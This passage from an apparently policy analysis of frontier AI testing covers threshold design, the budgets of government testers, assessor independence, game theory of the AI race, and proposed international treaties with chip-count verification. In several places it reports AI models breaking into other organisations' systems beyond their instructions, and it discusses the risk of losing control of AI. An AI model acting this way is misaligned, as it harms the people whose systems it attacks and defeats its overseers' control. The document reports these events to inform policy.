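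The pace matters for any law with a fixed timetable. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 between the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments and almost six between its yearly audits. A test that is demanding at first could be too easy to be useful a year later.

### How compute thresholds age

Compute thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The compute needed falls to 10^25 FLOP when 3^*t* = 10, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

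A threefold annual fall is a reasonable assumption, but it is not certain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which means a tenfold fall would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

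In the threefold case, a company could match in 2029 the performance of a model trained today with 10^26 operations and stay below the threshold in both California's law and the FRONTIER Act. Under the July text of the bill, officials must review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in efficiency, but they could only raise it.

One argument for raising the threshold is that a model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview may be less dangerous in three years than it is now, if software makers use powerful models to repair their products. This argument may not apply to pathogens, because people cannot repair their own bodies against a new one in the same way. A model that could design one might therefore stay just as dangerous. An official who could move the threshold in either direction could respond to both possibilities.

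Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model. UK AISI's results kept improving as it allowed more tokens, so two attackers with the same model may have very different abilities.

A capability threshold, such as the one Brundage and colleagues propose, doesn't become outdated in the same way. But it depends on test results, so a developer that wanted to avoid the rule would have a reason to test half-heartedly.

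A threshold based on the cost of training one model becomes outdated even faster than a compute threshold if chips also become cheaper. One based on a company's total AI spending avoids this problem, since a leading developer will probably keep spending heavily even as each model becomes more efficient. But it would not cover a small laboratory with one very efficient model. Congress could set a low compute threshold for a short outside test and impose the full duties only on models that do well in it.

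### Government budgets and staff

Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* gives the American testing centre's annual budget as $15 million and UK AISI's as nearly $90 million. Official documents broadly support both figures, though each needs qualifying.

Congress gave the centre, then called CAISI, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Federal Budget IQ quotes the same amount from the statement that accompanied the spending law. IFP says the other $5 million is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so that part is temporary. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million.

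Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give UK AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the planned amounts are about $89 million and $81 million, so "nearly $90 million" is last year's figure.

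| Body | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, appropriation | 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| CAISI, with its share of the loan | 2026 | About $15 million |
| CAISI, request to Congress | 2027 | $27 million |
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million (about $89 million) |
| UK AISI, planned in 2025 | 2026/27 | £60 million (about $81 million) |

The table also shows why published comparisons differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, which fits $89 million against $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the ratio at about eight to one, which fits $81 million against $10 million.

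Both governments plan to spend more. The slides *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the American request for 2027 at $28 million, slightly above the formal submission. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, but Congress would still have to decide later whether to provide the money. Representative Jay Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment. Britain's October Budget added £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread it over three years on top of the existing plan, UK AISI would have £100 million a year.

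According to NIST's submission, the centre expected to publish four evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 on its existing budget, or eight with the increase. Lee and Hedlin cite a Stanford count of 59 notable models from American developers in the previous year. Many of those were not frontier models, but eight reports would still leave large gaps. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including two for specialists in offensive hacking. The scientists would earn about $144,000 to $169,000, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers.

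UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI may have reported problems privately.

Money would not solve all of the American centre's problems. It lost two directors in 2026, one of them within days of his appointment, and by November it had no permanent leader. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to transfer three senior officials. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly before export controls forced the model offline in June, but that its findings had little influence on the decision.

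IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body with its own high-security computers, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. These are advocates' estimates, but $84 million is only about 2.5 per cent of what the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend on AI in an average year.

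### The supply of private evaluators

The United States does not yet license private evaluators, so there is no official count of them. The best-known specialists, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, are small compared with the companies they test. The EU's Code of Practice excuses developers from outside evaluation if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none, which suggests its drafters expected a shortage.

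Larger companies supply some of the materials. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the data company Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. But a company that sells services to AI developers might struggle to prove that it is independent of the industry, as a licensed assessor must.

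Compliance audits should be easier to staff, because accounting and consulting firms already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. Judging whether safeguards are adequate requires people who can attack a model or recognise a workable recipe for a toxin, and AI developers compete to hire them.

The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed assessor subcontract parts of its work to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole report. For example, a general audit firm could hold the licence and hire a small team of biologists for one part of the assessment. The specialists would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, which would exclude some with the closest ties to developers.

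A legal requirement for developers to buy assessments might also draw more firms into the market, though they would have very few clients in the top tier.

### Assessors paid by those they assess

Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and the scandal put Andersen out of business. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

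Systematic studies give a more mixed picture than the Enron case. Clive Lennox, in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), found that British companies avoided unfavourable audit reports through their decisions to keep or replace auditors. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), found no significant link between fees for non-audit services and auditors' willingness to warn that an American client might fail. They suggested that fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighed the attraction of the fees.

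That explanation is awkward for the FRONTIER Act, because its near-total immunity for licensed assessors would remove most of the fear of lawsuits.

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent checks found that 59 per cent did.

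The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. An AI assessor's judgement of adequacy is also harder to recheck than a smoke reading.

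Even so, Congress could adopt much of the design. Lee and Hedlin want an industry body or a government agency to choose and pay the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would already require large developers to pay the Commerce Department a registration fee, and a larger levy could fund assessments. Officials could repeat a sample of each assessor's tests if assessors had to keep full records of how they ran the tests.

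Assigning assessors at random would require several that can examine any large developer, but for some threats there may be only one or two. Until more exist, officials could approve each developer's choice of assessor and require the developer to change assessors every few years. Officials would also need enough skilled staff to recognise a poor assessment.

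## The case for an international agreement, and what states have agreed so far

A national tester can examine only the models within its own country's jurisdiction. If Congress passed the strictest of the testing bills, American officials could inspect OpenAI's next model before release but would have no right to enter a laboratory in Hangzhou. They could keep a Chinese model off the American market, but they could not stop someone abroad from using it to break into an American hospital's network or design a virus that later reached the United States.

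Australia has already had this problem with an ally's technology, because it had no say in how OpenAI ran the test that led to the Medicare breach. Borders matter even less once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Chinese companies do with many of their best models. Lee and Hedlin point out that developers then see far less of how people use or misuse their systems.

The case for an agreement also rests on competition, because a government that holds back its own developers may hand the lead to another country. The size of that risk depends on what the government requires. The National Security Agency review in the American AI Security Act would delay a model by 60 days at most, and a country could probably accept that delay even if others did not. A two-year pause in training larger models would set a country back much further if its rivals kept going. The argument for a treaty is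 therefore much stronger for limits on development than for testing.

### The race as a game

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their developers and letting them race. The table gives one state's payoff in invented units, where more is better. In the middle column, racing carries no risk of catastrophe. In the right-hand column, if one or both states race, there is a one-in-two chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

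| What happens | Payoff without risk of catastrophe | Payoff with a one-in-two risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both states race | 1 | 0.5 |
| This state restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a state gets 4 instead of 3 if the other state restrains its developers, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state races. Each state therefore races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3 by restraining their developers.

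In a prisoner's dilemma, even proof that the other state is keeping its promise doesn't make restraint the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains its developers. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so racing is better by one point at every value of *p*. Verification matters because it triggers a penalty for cheating. Suppose a state caught racing loses 2 points, through sanctions for example, and inspectors catch it with probability *q*. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 points for restraint when *q* is above one half.

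The right-hand column is an assurance game. Racing alone now gives 2, so a state that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. But it still prefers to race if its rival races, because 0.5 is better than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and fear can keep two states racing even though neither wants to. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing 0.5 + 1.5*p*, so restraint is better once *p* is above one third. A government that gave its rival a 20 per cent chance of keeping the agreement would race. If inspections raised that estimate to 60 per cent, it would hold back, without any threat of punishment.

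Which game the states are in depends on how dangerous they think the race is. With a risk *r* of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *r*), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when *r* is above 25 per cent. That assumes a catastrophe is no worse than falling behind. If a government valued it at −96 instead of 0, racing alone would be worth 4 − 100*r*, and the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on the odds and still be playing different games, and both would keep racing if either saw a prisoner's dilemma.

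The model leaves out the fact that states deal with each other year after year. The threat of resuming the race can therefore serve as the penalty for cheating, provided the cheating is caught before the state responsible has an unbeatable lead. The model also leaves out the danger that information can create. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of competing AI teams, that the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. Inspectors might therefore do better to confirm that states are keeping to a limit than to reveal how capable each side's AI is.

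Public statements are weak evidence of how the US and Chinese governments see the AI race. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Xi Jinping, China's leader, instead describes "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" (The Korea Times, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, 2026). China is behind, so it has an obvious reason to describe the race this way.

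### Staying ahead, or threatening sabotage

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the talks with China, argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A lead can help, because software makers can use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers have one as good. A developer a year ahead could also spend some of that year on safety without falling behind.

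But Bessent also claimed, in the interview that Frudd covers, that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". That is hard to reconcile with the breaches of 2026, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems. A lead over China would not have prevented any of them. A lead would protect the public from an unsafe model only if the leader was willing to use the extra time to be more cautious, and a government that believes the winner takes everything has little reason to allow that.

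In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's projects, first by cyberattack and then, if necessary, by striking data centres. They expect this threat to deter states from seeking such dominance.

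This kind of deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement or trust between states, but each state must know how close the other is to dominance. Finding that out would be much of the work of a treaty's inspectors, and without a treaty states would have to rely on spies. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not progress in a training run. A government that misjudged a rival's progress could start a war by bombing a data centre needlessly, or could act too late. Deterrence also does little about accidents in models that nobody regards as a bid for dominance.

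### Who would hold the power

Some opponents of a treaty worry less about losing the AI race than about the institution that would enforce the treaty. A body able to stop any large training run would need to monitor data centres worldwide, and whoever controlled it would decide who may build a very valuable technology. States that already had powerful models might also keep them while forbidding others to catch up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works in roughly this way. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members to forgo nuclear weapons, and several countries have complained for decades that the five have not disarmed as they promised.

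The most ambitious precedent is a 1946 United States proposal, never adopted, for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. No country could have vetoed punishments. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have an atomic bomb, rejected the plan because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority.

However, inspectors don't have to own what they inspect, and a treaty could limit what they may see and leave enforcement to governments. That would reduce the danger but also weaken the treaty. Having no agreement can concentrate power too. If Trump is right that the winner of the race wins everything, one government or a few companies would hold the power that critics are afraid to give an international body, without anyone else's consent.

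### The Council of Europe's convention

Only one international treaty deals with AI in general. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, but China has not signed.

The convention binds only states that have ratified it, not those that have only signed. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. American ratification looks unlikely under Trump.

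Article 16 of the convention requires parties to have measures to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. The article doesn't require anyone outside the company to do the testing, and "where appropriate" leaves most of the decision to each government. Parties must also assess whether they need a moratorium or a ban on particular uses.

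The exemptions matter more for frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also does not cover research and development before a system becomes available, unless the tests themselves could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's unreleased research model would probably have been exempt until it began attacking other people's systems, and whether it was still exempt after that is open to dispute. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks by other suitable means. The parties report to a conference of their own representatives, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

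### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities each year. The Assembly told them to leave out military uses and not to prescribe policies. When it appointed the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against.

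The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers can compare their approaches at these meetings, but they cannot adopt binding rules there.

Neither body can examine a model or ask a developer for one. The panel could still help with a treaty later by helping states agree about the danger, because states that disagree about it are unlikely to agree on limits. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body that assesses climate research, published its first report in 1990, two years before states agreed on the UN climate convention. But climate scientists work mostly from data they can share, while much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to a few companies, and the UN panel has no power to obtain it.

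### Summits and company promises

Governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023. The declarations from these summits are not binding, and they have covered frontier testing less as more governments have taken part.

| Declaration | Who endorsed it | Frontier testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Gives developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including by testing |
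| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Plans shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | No specific commitment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |

Companies promised more than governments did. At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the risk assessments, so a company could comply by stating that it involved none.

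Anthropic signed the commitments before it dropped its own pledge to pause. The commitments and the pledge differ enough for the company to argue that it still complies with the commitments, and no court or agency is responsible for deciding whether it does.

One Chinese developer, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed at Seoul. Lee and Hedlin describe a framework that Zhipu has since begun to develop with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Under the framework, a developer can publish the weights of a "green" model. A "yellow" model gets a staged release, or stays on the developer's own servers, while evaluators study the weights. The developer holds back a "red" model pending review. The scheme is voluntary, but it deals with open weights, which most Western safety rules hardly cover.

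### Government testers working together

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

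This is the only one of the international arrangements that focuses mainly on testing. Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models, partly to find out why their results differ. An international agreement would need this work, because a limit on dangerous capabilities is of little use if two testers can disagree about whether the same model exceeds it.

Membership in the network does not require a country to test models or entitle it to access them. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from testers outside the United States, even though Britain was a member. China, whose models American officials most want to know about, is not a member and takes no part in the network's work on testing methods.

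### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer agreement during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government promised to test or restrict any model.

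The United States and China don't fully agree on what to call the subject. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American account, in which both leaders adopt the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI", and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

A working channel between the US and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese electricity grid without instructions, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could call promptly to explain what had happened and help engineers stop the agent. But they would have to admit that an American company had lost control of a model and reveal something about what the model could do. Chinese officials would also have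 to believe the explanation, even though a state that had ordered an attack could make the same call.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. Lee and Hedlin see a more basic obstacle in that neither government reliably receives the information from its own companies. American developers have no federal duty to report incidents, and many of the people in China with the most technical experience work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records. The incident reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act would therefore also make the channel more useful.

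On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

On 16 November VOA (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the mechanism was not yet operating and that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Reports of the leaders' next meeting gave no sign that the mechanism had since begun operating.

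### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting, their third of the year, lasted about an hour and that a fourth is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December. China says they promised to cooperate more on AI and to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

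Bessent described the most specific result in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's words alongside Xinhua's report, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

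The leaders could put things in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

An unwritten understanding can still influence what armed forces do, especially if both leaders repeat it to their generals. But outsiders cannot tell what would break this one. Bessent did not define a "major" action, and a human could be "involved" by approving a list of targets that a machine had produced seconds earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The understanding also does not cover testing,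 because it concerns how armed forces use AI, not which models companies may build or release.

### Trump's objection and China's position

Trump rejected "globalist regulation" on the day he met Xi. He told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States would not allow anyone to stifle it. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the rules destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd.

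These statements are compatible if Trump objects mainly to rules made by an international body and is open to a deal between two governments. His government's vote against the UN panel fits that reading. He has been less consistent about whether he wants new rules at all. According to The Korea Times, he wrote in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

China is publicly more supportive of international rules. It wants the UN to have a central role, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Asked later by a reporter about an American-led agreement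 on AI supply chains, a ministry spokesperson opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

China would gain from this programme even if AI were harmless, because it wants the United States to relax its controls on advanced chips. Its concern about safety could still be sincere. Its willingness to accept foreign checks on its own developers would be a better test of that, but none of these statements includes such an offer. Lee and Hedlin expect that it will take a long time to reach binding agreements that each side can verify.

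### Calls for more

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, had more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to make these limits verifiable and enforceable. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but they left the choice of limits to governments. The deadline is weeks away, and governments have announced no such agreement.

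A month later the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing artificial superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. This goes further than most red lines because it would stop a line of research instead of forbidding particular uses or behaviour. It leaves open who would judge whether scientists had reached agreement, and a single government could not make that judgement for everyone.

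In 2026 employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

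A company can take the first step without anyone's permission. The second step, coordination, is harder because American competitors that agree to slow down could face an antitrust case, so they would want the government's approval or a new statute. The third step depends on governments. Amodei has conflicting interests here, since a slower race would hurt Anthropic's growth but could also protect its position.

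Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November. He found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence without waiting for 2027. If Congress did so and China did not, the United States would be restraining itself alone, the outcome with the lowest payoff for a state in both versions of the game.

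## What treaty proposals would require, and how compliance could be checked

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also calls for international agreements. No government has published a draft, but researchers have worked out four main designs. States could cap the size of training runs, pause development when tests give bad results, adopt common standards under an inspecting agency, or leave the most advanced work to a joint laboratory.

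### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that artificial superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. To prevent that, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a 15-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

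Parties would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. Nobody can predict which training run would produce it, so the draft would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP, with specific exemptions. This limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and less than the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

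Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Such a cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, so a Chinese inspector could block a project at an American university. Officials could exempt uses they considered safe, such as medical technology.

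An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, monitor training and update the thresholds. *Article III*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead have a conference of all parties elect the council. This would give smaller states a say, but the United States and China might refuse to let others outvote them on their own security.

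If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make a state give up chips or call for sanctions. The council would act by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. The draft would also let any party act alone on credible evidence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state keeping that promise after an air strike on its territory.

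A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to remove or disable its larger chip clusters under supervision. A government withdrawing to build advanced AI would have little reason to cooperate. The draft does not specify how many states would have to ratify it before it took effect.

MIRI suggests reaching the agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations, followed by secure channels between officials, advance notice of large training runs and verification trials. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would be an early step. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the conference version of the draft that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

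### A pause that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". Government institutes such as UK AISI would set a compute threshold and test models above it at intervals during training. Developers would have to convince the institutes that a model posed no unacceptable risk. If they could not, their government would have to make them pause development.

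If most models turned out to be safe, a pause triggered by test results would restrict development much less than a fixed cap. But tests cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a cautious institute might never be convinced that a model is safe, while a lenient one might accept almost any evidence. Security rules might also limit each institute to testing models from its own country, so American officials would have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to decide which test results would trigger a pause.

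### Common standards, or a single laboratory

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Similarly, if American aviation officials find that another country supervises its airlines poorly, those airlines cannot start new routes to the United States.

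Under this design, governments can use trade restrictions as a penalty instead of force. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. The threat is weaker against the United States or China, because countries that cut off trade with either would also hurt themselves. Trade restrictions also have little effect on a model that a company never sells, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

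In the fourth design, states would pool their most advanced work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It also proposes that only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) should train models above 10^24 FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for everyone.

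A joint laboratory could remove some of the pressure to race, since members would share the results. It would also concentrate power and give thieves a single target. Members would still need to check that nobody was running a rival project, so it would need much the same verification as a cap. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty's rules.

| | MIRI's cap | Conditional treaty | Standards agency | Joint laboratory (MAGIC) |
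|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Training above the limit; research towards superintelligence | Continuing after institutes find unacceptable risk | Trading in AI products with uncertified states | Training above the limit elsewhere |
| Threshold | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for existing models | Set by the institutes | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Inspecting body | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Network of government institutes; possibly an international inspectorate | International AI Organization | Left to negotiators |
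| Entry into force | No number of ratifications | Not specified | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators |
| Sanctions | From extra monitoring to military force | Not specified | Loss of trade | Left to negotiators |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, giving up chips | Not specified | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators |

### How many chips a banned run needs

Most of these proposals rely on counting chips, because inspectors can count hardware more easily than they can recognise a dangerous program. Assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The time a run takes is then:

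seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 70 kW | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | 289 days |
| 29,000 | 20 MW | 1 day | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues would let owners keep up to 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They calculate that 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, rather than the five years implied by the table. They assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Even at the table's slower speed, 16 chips could give an existing model 10^23 FLOP of further training in six months. A cheat could therefore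 break the limit on improving existing models much sooner than the limit on training new ones.

Large runs are easier to find because they need large sites. The 29,000 chips in the table use about as much electricity as 17,000 American homes, before counting cooling and other equipment. Sixteen chips use less electricity than two electric cars charging at home.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's 10^24 cap in a month but would need eight years to reach 10^26. States could therefore verify a 10^26 cap much more reliably, but it would allow runs a hundred times larger.

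### Finding the chips

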